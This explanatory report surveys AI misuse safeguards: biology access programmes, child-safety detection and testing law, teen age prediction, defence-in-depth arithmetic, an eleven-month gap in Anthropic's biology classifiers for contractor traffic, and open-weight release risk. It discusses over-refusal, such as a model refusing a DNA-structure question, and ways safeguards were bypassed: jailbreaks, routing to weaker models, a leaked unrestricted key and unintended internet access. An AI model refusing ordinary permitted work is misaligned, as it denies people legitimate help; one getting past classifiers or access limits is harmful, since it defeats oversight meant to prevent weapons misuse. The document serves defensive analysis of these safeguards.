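| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked it on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis |
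| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms as a source of painkillers | Mostly allowed it | Research assistance |
| Redesigned toxins for a national programme | Mostly allowed it | Research assistance and deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep beginners from making known weapons, so research by trained scientists on new toxins was largely outside its scope. The company concludes that no classifier can both permit beneficial work and prevent harmful work in such fields, because it can't reliably infer the user's intent from the text. In the last two cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, which are much easier to enforce than a rule about intent.

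These cases are weaker evidence of weapons development than they may sound. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) objects that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that the law provides no guardrails. Gounder writes that the company blocked all five cases, but the classifier let through most of the work in three of them. The point about the law still matters, because a company with different priorities could have helped with all of the work.

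### Scientists who need the answers

Biologists have complained loudly about the safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some work sessions stopped partway through. The August update let through far more everyday and medical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

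The refusals can also look arbitrary. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an earlier Claude Opus model that refused a question about the structure of DNA the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing, which Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. DeepSeek's answer took under four minutes and cost five cents.

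This example shows how little some refusals achieve. If a free model answers just as well, refusing delays an honest researcher while barely hindering a malicious one. But a single harmless question can't show that open-weight models would match Claude on dangerous work. Strict limits make more sense where a model is much more capable than open-weight models, which is Anthropic's argument for the limits on Fable 5.

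Developers have responded to the complaints mainly by giving vetted scientists special access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards adapted to professional research. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, other biology and chemistry researchers are limited to Opus models for now.

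OpenAI has several such schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers selected institutions a less restricted service after a review that includes their biosafety and security. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its mainline models, OpenAI asks organisations to explain what they want to do. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access, each with its own safeguards, to OpenAI's most capable biology model, which is separate from the mainline models.

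Vetting researchers' institutions probably works better for biology than for hacking, because dangerous experiments need laboratories, equipment and staff that a developer can ask about. It is still imperfect, since the chikungunya researchers were real scientists at a real institute, and the institute was part of what worried Anthropic. Vetting also favours researchers in some countries. Mythos 5.1 is so far available only to a group of US organisations, so a virologist studying an outbreak elsewhere has to use a weaker Claude model or an open-weight one. In a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, the virologist might perhaps turn to the kind of reseller that the company is trying to shut down.

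## Child safety

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries, so developers can't make an exception for vetted experts, as they can when they offer a virologist a less restricted model. A company that collected abuse images as training examples, or let its model produce some as a test, could be committing a crime. Developers therefore can't use much of their ordinary training and testing against this harm, though they can use it for other child safety matters.

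### Three matters under one label

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) has a single list of what the company forbids. It includes CSAM, grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), encouraging minors to diet unhealthily, and setting them dangerous challenges. A developer has to handle at least three different matters here:

| Matter | What decides the answer | Forbidden | Allowed |
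|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and exploitation | The content, whoever asks | Writing messages to groom a child | Explaining how to recognise grooming |
| Other harm to children | The content and its likely use | Helping a parent hide violent punishment from a school | Explaining which punishments are illegal |
| Protection of young users | The user's age as well as the content | Telling a 14-year-old how to load a rifle | Telling an adult hunter the same |

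A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single child-safety score would be hard to interpret.

### Training without unsafe examples

For other categories of harmful content, developers collect unsafe examples or have a model write them, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons. They can't legally do either with child abuse images. The law on text varies between countries. Britain, for example, has an offence of possessing written guidance on abusing children.

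Supervised fine-tuning partly avoids the problem, because each example needs only a request and a refusal. Reinforcement learning is harder, because a model that sometimes complies will produce forbidden material during training. With an image generator, each of those failures could produce an illegal image.

To measure how often a jailbreak works, a tester has to let some attempts succeed, but OpenAI writes that US law forbids red-teaming a model with child sexual abuse material, even if it is simulated. A developer may therefore know less about its safeguards against abuse images than about its safeguards against nerve agents.

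Developers can still build detectors with help from child-protection bodies that lawfully handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI train and evaluate the image classifier it released in November 2026.

### Matching files against known images

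The simplest detector compares each file with a list of abuse images that investigators have already identified. An ordinary digital fingerprint is no use for this, because it changes completely if somebody resizes the picture. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same. A basic version works like this:

1. The program shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares.
2. It compares neighbouring squares and records a 1 if the left one is brighter and a 0 if it isn't. With 64 comparisons, the fingerprint has 64 digits.
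3. It counts the digits that differ from each fingerprint on the list.
4. If the count is at or below a threshold, it reports a match.

The fingerprint of a resized cat photograph might differ from that of the original in three digits, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. If a difference of eight digits or fewer counts as a match, two random fingerprints match about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. But if the program compares every picture with a list of a million entries, about one harmless picture in 3,600 would match by chance. Real systems therefore need more detailed fingerprints than this one, and people to confirm the matches.

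The company running the check needs only the fingerprints, so it doesn't need to hold the images on the list. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for other developers recommends matching technology such as PhotoDNA, along with lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity.

Hash matching misses any image not on a list of known images. NCMEC has a list of known AI-generated material, but a generator can produce a new picture every time. Finding new images takes a classifier, which makes more mistakes than hash matching.

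OpenAI estimates that its new classifier flags 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool and finds roughly as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 250 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 250, so the abusive share would rise from 25% to about 48%. Fewer false flags mean fewer mistaken accusations and less work for reviewers, but the estimate doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

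Early users measured different aspects of the classifier's performance. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which measures precision. SafetyKit reported that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall for one kind of material.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. Thiel used hash matching and classifiers instead of viewing the images, and a Canadian child-protection centre verified suspected matches. The search found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew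 it and released a cleaned version in 2024.

The confirmed images made up roughly one in five million, so a developer checking samples by hand would almost certainly have missed them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hash matching finds only known images. Anyone who downloaded the full set of images may have possessed illegal material without knowing it.

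An image generator might produce abuse images even if a search removed every such image from its training data. Like a language model trained on filtered text, it can combine things it has learned separately, in this case adult sexual content and ordinary photographs of children. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and others therefore advise keeping the two out of the same training set.

Developers of image generators are advised to remove either images of children or sexual content from the training data, but both options have drawbacks. A model trained without images of children can't illustrate a school textbook, so removing the sexual content is usually better for a general-purpose product. But if the developer releases the weights, other people can train the model further on sexual content.

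### The Safety by Design promises

In April 2024, four months after the LAION-5B discovery, large AI companies signed a set of principles called Safety by Design. The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and reports that the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human drew up the principles. The companies promised to keep CSAM out of their training data and to avoid datasets with a high risk of containing it. According to The Verge's *The biggest AI companies agree to crack down on child abuse images*, they also promised to "stress-test" their models and to release only those evaluated for child safety. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Adopting safety by design principles* (2024), the working group also agreed to publish progress updates every year.

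It is hard to tell how well the companies have kept these promises. OpenAI's 2025 announcement describes removing CSAM from training data and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities, as the principles require. But it gives no figures for how much the company found or how much its filters miss, and doesn't address each commitment. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) is mainly about strengthening US child-protection frameworks. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, has guidance on transparency reporting for generative AI, which could make reports easier to compare if companies used it.

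The promise to stress-test models was difficult to keep from the start. If OpenAI is right about US law, a US company can check whether its model refuses suspicious requests, but can't legally do thorough adversarial testing of whether an image generator produces CSAM. A model described as "evaluated for child safety" may therefore have been tested much less than a reader would assume.

### What Beam's tests covered

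Reflection AI reports that it tested Beam only with text, and only on subjects that the law allows red-teamers to use. The harmful requests covered grooming, sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), sex trafficking and content that presents abuse as normal. People and models wrote the requests, some as single questions and others as longer conversations.

The company also included harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, such as disclosures of abuse, educational questions, and parents' questions about how to recognise grooming.

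Reflection AI publishes no results for the sexual category, for either harmful or harmless requests. It says the range of topics allowed a "comprehensive review", but outsiders can't check this without a number. The closest published figures are for other categories and can't be used to estimate the missing results. Beam refused or pivoted on 91.0% of harmful requests about sex crimes that don't involve CSAM, and on 96.0% in the adult sexual category, which includes content where a person's age is ambiguous.

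There is a figure for non-sexual harm to children, a category that includes isolation, trafficking, abusive discipline and concealing abuse:

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 88.5% |
| Beam | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.0% |

Beam is close to the top, but under the company's strict scoring it still failed on one harmful request in eight.

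### Laws that permit testing

Britain has gone furthest towards allowing the missing tests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that a tester who accidentally made a criminal image while checking a model could be committing an offence. The charity also counted 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. These figures cover only what reached one charity, and the true amount is certainly much larger. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder.

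In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise testers. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. According to the government, the clause as drafted lets ministers make regulations that can give the people they authorise a defence to the relevant offences, but does not itself allow anyone to test. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force that June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

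The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under that wording, someone who retrains an open-weight model for this purpose would be guilty, but the developer of a general-purpose model would probably not be, even if somebody misused it. The official text still marks the offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

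When authorised testers succeed in attacking an image generator, they create another illegal image, which someone must then secure or destroy. Not testing is worse, because offenders will try the same attacks after release and developers will learn about the weaknesses from them. Allowing a small number of authorised testers to work under strict rules seems a sensible compromise. The British scheme permits this testing but does not by itself require developers to have it done.

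In the United States, OpenAI has supported a New York bill that would protect companies' efforts to detect, classify and reduce harmful AI-generated content.

### Detection and reporting in use

A hosted service can check what users upload as well as what the model produces. OpenAI reported in 2025 that some users had uploaded abuse images and asked for descriptions of them, and that others had tried to draw the model into sexual stories about children. The company checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, and uses other classifiers on the conversation. Trained staff review what the classifiers flag.

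US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, a step with no equivalent in the cyber or weapons categories. The law doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI says it reports every instance, including requests for CSAM, and immediately bans the account. If there are signs that abuse is continuing, staff send NCMEC a further report for priority handling. A useful report includes details such as the time, account and IP address, so that investigators can find the person involved.

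A false positive can therefore do far more damage in child safety than in other categories. A chemist whose question is wrongly blocked loses a few minutes, while a parent who uploads a photograph of a child's rash for medical advice could be reported for a serious crime. Human review before a report is a necessary protection, but it exposes reviewers to very distressing material. In its guidance, OpenAI tells developers to fund training and well-being support for these reviewers.

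In November 2026, OpenAI added a milder response for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT. The service removes the conversation, explains the consequences, points the user to specialist help and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which works to prevent abuse, advised OpenAI, and two academics independently evaluated a trial of the messages. Newsroom America does not report the result, so it is unclear how many people the warnings deter. A warning is proportionate for an ambiguous first search but would be far too weak for someone who uploads an abuse image.

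Almost none of this works for an open-weight model on a private computer, where prevention depends on the training data and on refusals that the user may be able to remove.

### Age prediction and teenagers

The same answer can be fine for an adult and wrong for a child, so the developer has to estimate the user's age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) states that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses the age the user gives, how old the account is, when the person is active and what they talk about.

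Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has a million accounts, a tenth of which belong to teenagers, and that its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of teenagers but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would move 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults into the restricted version and miss 10,000 teenagers. A third of the people in the restricted version would then be adults. At OpenAI, adults misclassified in this way have to confirm their age through an outside company, Persona, to leave the restricted version.

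On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17. The accompanying rules forbid romantic language and first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up, but several other protections failed:

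- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.
- Parents linked to more than a dozen new accounts got no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.
- After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which it should have directed the user to crisis support.

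The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Its test accounts may not have behaved like those of real teenagers, who leave months of evidence about their age. But the system should still have caught a plain statement that the user is 13, since stated age is one of its signals. The delay in alerts may be deliberate, because waiting for a pattern avoids frightening parents over a single remark, but the system could then miss a child in immediate danger. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, and says it keeps full control over its results.

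OpenAI announced changes on 30 October, about three weeks after the assessment. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the age predictor now keeps checking for new signals and can reclassify a user later. Teenage accounts will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when the question looks harmless. ChatGPT will also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks, and can end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

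Under the rule on weapons and security systems, the response can depend on the user's estimated age. An adult's question about how a door lock works is clearly harmless, but a 15-year-old who asks the same question for a school project could now get a refusal. OpenAI accepts more over-refusal for teenagers than for adults, which is defensible for weapons but harder to justify for locks. If the age predictor still misses teenagers who registered as adults, the stricter rule will mostly affect those who gave their real age.

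### A survivor, a teacher and a novelist

A woman who was abused by a relative as a child might ask a model to help her write a statement to the police. She needs a calm, useful answer, and a refusal might discourage her from telling anyone else. But her message contains much of what a safety classifier is trained to detect. Two rules could also lead a model to refuse if it applied them literally. AILuminate counts even a description of child sexual abuse as unacceptable, and OpenAI's rules forbid transforming sexual content about minors that a user supplies. The model should be able to help her put events in order and state them plainly, without adding any detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to recognise that they need better rules for this, since they jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond to disclosures of abuse.

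If the person is still a child, the answer also has to address the danger. OpenAI's guidance tells developers to refer children at immediate risk to emergency services, and to direct children whose images are online to services that can help remove the images.

A model should give a full answer to a teacher who asks about the warning signs of grooming. If he then asks for a realistic series of messages to show his class, the model can offer a few short examples and explain what makes each one suspicious. A complete, convincing script would also be useful to an offender, and the model can't confirm that the user is a teacher. The short examples probably make for a better lesson too.

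A model can help a novelist write about a man who was abused at school, including his memories, his marriage and the trial of his abuser, but it should not write a sexual scene involving him as a child. Abuse is a serious literary subject, and a model that refused to discuss it could not help a student with Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*. The model should refuse the sexual scene even if the novelist argues that the boy is invented and no real child would be harmed, because people seeking abusive material also present their requests as fiction, and the model can't reliably tell them apart from novelists. The refusal restricts the novelist fairly little, since the model can still help with the rest of the book, and a writer who believes the scene is necessary can write it without the model.

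## Whether the layers protect better together

Every safeguard described so far sometimes fails. Developers reply that no single safeguard has to be enough on its own. Defence in depth means using several imperfect protections against the same misuse, so that an attempt that gets past one may still fail at the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the idea to a model's whole life, from sealed-off test environments during research to blocking and monitoring after release.

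Anthropic relied on the same idea in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards to prevent its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Its plan combined real-time classifiers, later checks of conversations, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, intelligence about attackers, and rapid responses to new attacks.

The case for expecting the combination to be much safer than its parts has three premises:

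1. Each layer stops some misuse that would otherwise succeed.
2. The layers fail for different reasons.
3. All the layers cover all the traffic.

### What each layer adds

In an August 2026 survey of safeguards against extreme misuse, GovAI and the Safe AI Forum describe five practices among leading developers: filtering pretraining data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. Evaluations help the developer decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards, but they don't stop misuse themselves.

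Developers don't all use the same layers of protection. For example, OpenAI filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data for an open-weight model, while Anthropic decided against such filtering.

A layer that works well alone may add little to the others. Switching off OpenAI's system-level cyber safeguards for approved users barely changed how many advanced requests GPT-5.6 Sol completed, because the model refused nearly all of them. Anthropic's classifiers made a much bigger difference on model-written jailbreaks, which often got past the assistant's own refusals, leaving the classifiers far more to catch. To learn what a layer adds, developers should therefore test it on attempts that have already got past the other layers.

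### Layers that fail together

Suppose that a system has three layers and each misses 10% of misuse attempts. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts get through. Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats every layer in 5% of attempts. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so in the other 95% of attempts it misses about 5.3%. With a miss rate m for each layer and a share s of attempts that exploit the weakness, the share that gets past n layers is

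s + (1 − s)xⁿ, where x = (m − s) / (1 − s)

These are the results for 100,000 attempts:

| Layers | Successes if failures are independent | Successes with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| Three | 100 | 5,014 |
| Three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 10 | 5,001 |
| Three, plus a fourth without it | 10 | 501 |

With the shared weakness, the three layers let through 50 times as many attacks as multiplying their miss rates predicts. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each misses 10% of attacks with or without the shared weakness. A fourth layer of the same kind would stop almost no further attacks, while one that fails for other reasons would stop nine-tenths of those that still get through.

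Even 5% may be too optimistic, because attackers don't pick their methods at random. An attacker who finds the shared weakness can use it every time and may tell others.

A gap in the harm policy could plausibly cause all three layers to fail together, even if each works as designed. If the policy doesn't cover some kind of dangerous help, annotators will label that help safe, safety training will teach the assistant to provide it, and a classifier trained on the same labels will let it through.

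A shared source of training examples can have a similar effect. Anthropic develops its biology classifier's training data from a set of written rules, so anything the rules leave out will also be missing from the examples. If the developer writes its tests from the same rules, the tests won't cover it either.

The layers may also share a base model. Anthropic fine-tuned the classifier behind its probe from Claude Haiku 4.5 and uses it to guard other Claude models. If the assistant misinterprets an obscure dialect or specialist jargon, a classifier from the same family may well make the same mistake. Developers could reduce this overlap by building one layer on another company's model or having a separate team write its tests.

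Two experiments give some idea of how much layers overlap. On jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe overlapped less with an external classifier than two external classifiers did with each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, data filtering and circuit breaking each covered a weakness in the other, but the combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information. Layers with different weaknesses can work well against an attacker who uses one method but badly against one who combines two. Neither experiment measured how much misuse gets past every layer of a finished product.

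The layers sometimes protect better together than they would if their failures were independent, because getting past one can make another harder to get past. A user who pastes in documents to supply knowledge that was filtered out of the model's training data also gives a classifier more to detect. Disguising a request to fool a classifier can make the assistant's answer worse. Multiplying the layers' miss rates can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low, so developers have to test the whole system.

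### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Even independent layers protect only the traffic that passes through them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) disclosed that one large stream of traffic had bypassed the company's biology classifiers. It came from people paid to converse with Claude models and rate their answers, providing human feedback for training.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers checked none of the conversations on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic released its first models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed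 set of answers. Outside vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors did not adequately screen for people who might want to make such weapons.

The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received a list of suspicious conversations. A single setting therefore disabled two layers that seem separate, blocking and later review. The models' refusal training presumably still applied, which is an argument for having more than one kind of safeguard.

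A small gap in coverage can undo much of the benefit of a strong layer. Suppose that refusals alone miss 10% of misuse attempts, and that refusals and classifiers together miss 0.1%. If 1% of attempts arrive by a route without classifiers, the share that succeeds is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

The gap affects only one attempt in a hundred but doubles the number of successes. If attackers learn which route is open, they will move to it, and the overall success rate will approach 10%.

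Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

This is a very small number for 133 million exchanges, and it is good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that no careful individual misused them. Without a figure for Sonnet 5's recall on this traffic, nobody can estimate how many harmful transcripts it missed, and it may miss some of the same things as the Claude-based classifiers that should have been running. A person could also have split a project into questions that each looked like ordinary biology.

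In a footnote, Anthropic writes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. The 378 red-teaming transcripts therefore need checking as carefully as the 62 others, for example against each worker's assigned tasks. Even so, a review months later would be too late to stop an attacker from reading the answers.

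Anthropic had published its previous *Risk Report* (2026) in February, while the gap was still open, so it judged the danger from biological weapons without knowing that part of its traffic lacked a safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the later report, notes that the company has since raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it is still no higher than "low".

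In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the company's main worry is that similar gaps may exist, and past incidents support that worry. A small number of contractors also obtained a key that let them converse with Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions, although Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Claude models also had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, which Anthropic noticed only when it searched its records after incidents at OpenAI. Mowshowitz concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may instead have found a way around them.

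Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has also asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of best practices. Developers could check coverage more directly by sending a harmless test phrase, which the classifiers must flag, through every route to the model every day. This would show within a day if the classifiers had stopped running, though it wouldn't measure how good they are.

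### Which layers remain after an open release

With a closed model, the developer can find a gap like this and fix it. With an open-weight model, much of the traffic never reaches the developer. The survey's five practices therefore provide quite different protection in the two cases:

| Practice | Closed release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Remains, but users can supply missing information | Remains until someone teaches the model the missing material |
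| Post-training | Remains, but jailbreaks may defeat it | Remains until someone trains the refusals away |
| Monitoring | Works on all traffic that the developer routes through it | Works only if the person running the model chooses to use it |
| Access control | The developer can vet users and close accounts | Ends when the weights become public |
| Evaluation before deployment | Informs a decision that the developer can reverse | Informs a decision that nobody can reverse |

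In an open-weight model, the only layers that necessarily remain are data filtering and training on labelled conversations. Both act through the weights, so someone with the data and equipment to retrain the model can attack both. Against such a person, the model is much less protected than one would expect from the number of layers.

People other than the developer can add protection. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. For instance, a site that hosts model weights could refuse to distribute versions with the safety training removed, although this wouldn't affect copies that people already have.

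### Risk compared with what is already available

Reflection AI defends the release of Beam mainly by comparing it with other open-weight models. Its argument concerns marginal risk:

marginal risk = P(serious harm if Beam is released) − P(serious harm if Beam is withheld)

If an attacker could do just as well with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, withholding Beam would deprive honest users of a useful model and hardly affect the attacker. This is a good reason not to blame Beam for all the harm someone might do with it, and a reason for developers to compare models directly instead of reporting a frightening benchmark score on its own.

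The argument depends on the other models being good substitutes. Beam's rank among open-weight models varied widely between SecureBio's biology tests, so the other models may be better substitutes for some kinds of help than for others. An attacker can also use several models, each for what it does best, so a new model could add to the risk even if it is no better overall than those already available.

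Small increases in risk also compound. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5% over what was available before, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and withdrawing published weights can't lower that baseline. The comparison is even less clear when models are released close together. Meta released Muse Spark Open one day before Reflection AI released Beam, and two companies in that position could each treat the other's model as already available.

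A developer who ignored marginal risk could also make a poor decision by holding back a cautious model while people used more permissive ones. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash declined far fewer harmful requests about biological weapons than Beam did. People who aren't seeking a model without safeguards would be better protected with Beam, but anyone who wants help with a weapon can still choose DeepSeek.

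It makes sense to estimate both the total risk and the risk a release adds, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic's August report does. A developer can use the added risk to decide whether to release a model. The total risk shows whether society needs other protections, such as controls on dangerous materials, whatever the developer decides.

### From layers to a release decision

A developer can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for misuse safeguards might have these steps:

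1. Describe who might misuse the model, and what help they would need.
2. Estimate how much of that help the model could give without safeguards.
3. Show how each safeguard would stop it, and which traffic each one covers.
4. Attack the whole system and measure what gets through.
5. Compare the remaining risk with a limit chosen in advance.
6. State which new findings would reopen the decision.

Anthropic's ASL-3 report follows much the same order, from a threat model to a plan for safeguards, then tests of their effectiveness and a judgement on whether they are sufficient together. Anthropic also acknowledges in it that their effectiveness may change, and promises continued monitoring. The tests include human red-teaming of earlier classifier versions, automated evaluations, and further red-teaming before release. Tests like these measure how hard the classifiers are to beat. They wouldn't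 reveal a platform on which the classifiers never ran, as in the gap in the contractor traffic that began the same month.

Estimating the remaining risk is also difficult. In its August assessment of new kinds of biological and chemical weapon, Anthropic gave each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to make one. It gave each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. For ten groups, the risk would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall figures Mowshowitz quotes.

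The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the calculation is too uncertain to settle whether a model is safe enough. Mowshowitz also thinks several inputs are too low, particularly the chance that a large state would try if it expected to succeed. Even a small probability matters. Anthropic puts the expected damage from a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a 0.2% chance would mean expected damage of tens of billions a year.

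Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. If attackers could easily defeat the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose much the same risk, so the decision to release it was largely a judgement about the classifiers and other protections around the model.

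In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its protections were not yet good enough for the next models. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This pause is separate from the training delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

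A safety case should lead to a pause when the safeguards fall short, and pausing is costly for a company that earns money from its models. But a pause on general release still allows other uses. The 50,000 contractors were not using the public product, so a similar pause in 2025 would not necessarily have stopped their unfiltered conversations. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to decide that the filters have improved enough, so it is important that someone else can check.

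Outside review of Anthropic's safeguards has been limited. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules on selecting reviewers, when they work and what access they get.

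The evaluation group METR examined part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That part concerns harm that models might cause on their own initiative, so the review did not cover the safeguards against weapons. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

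A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find flaws in its reasoning, but would struggle to find a missing safeguard that the company has not noticed. For that reason, even a very good reviewer might have accepted Anthropic's assessment in February 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. These evaluators could list every route to a model, send test requests through each one and check whether the classifiers respond.
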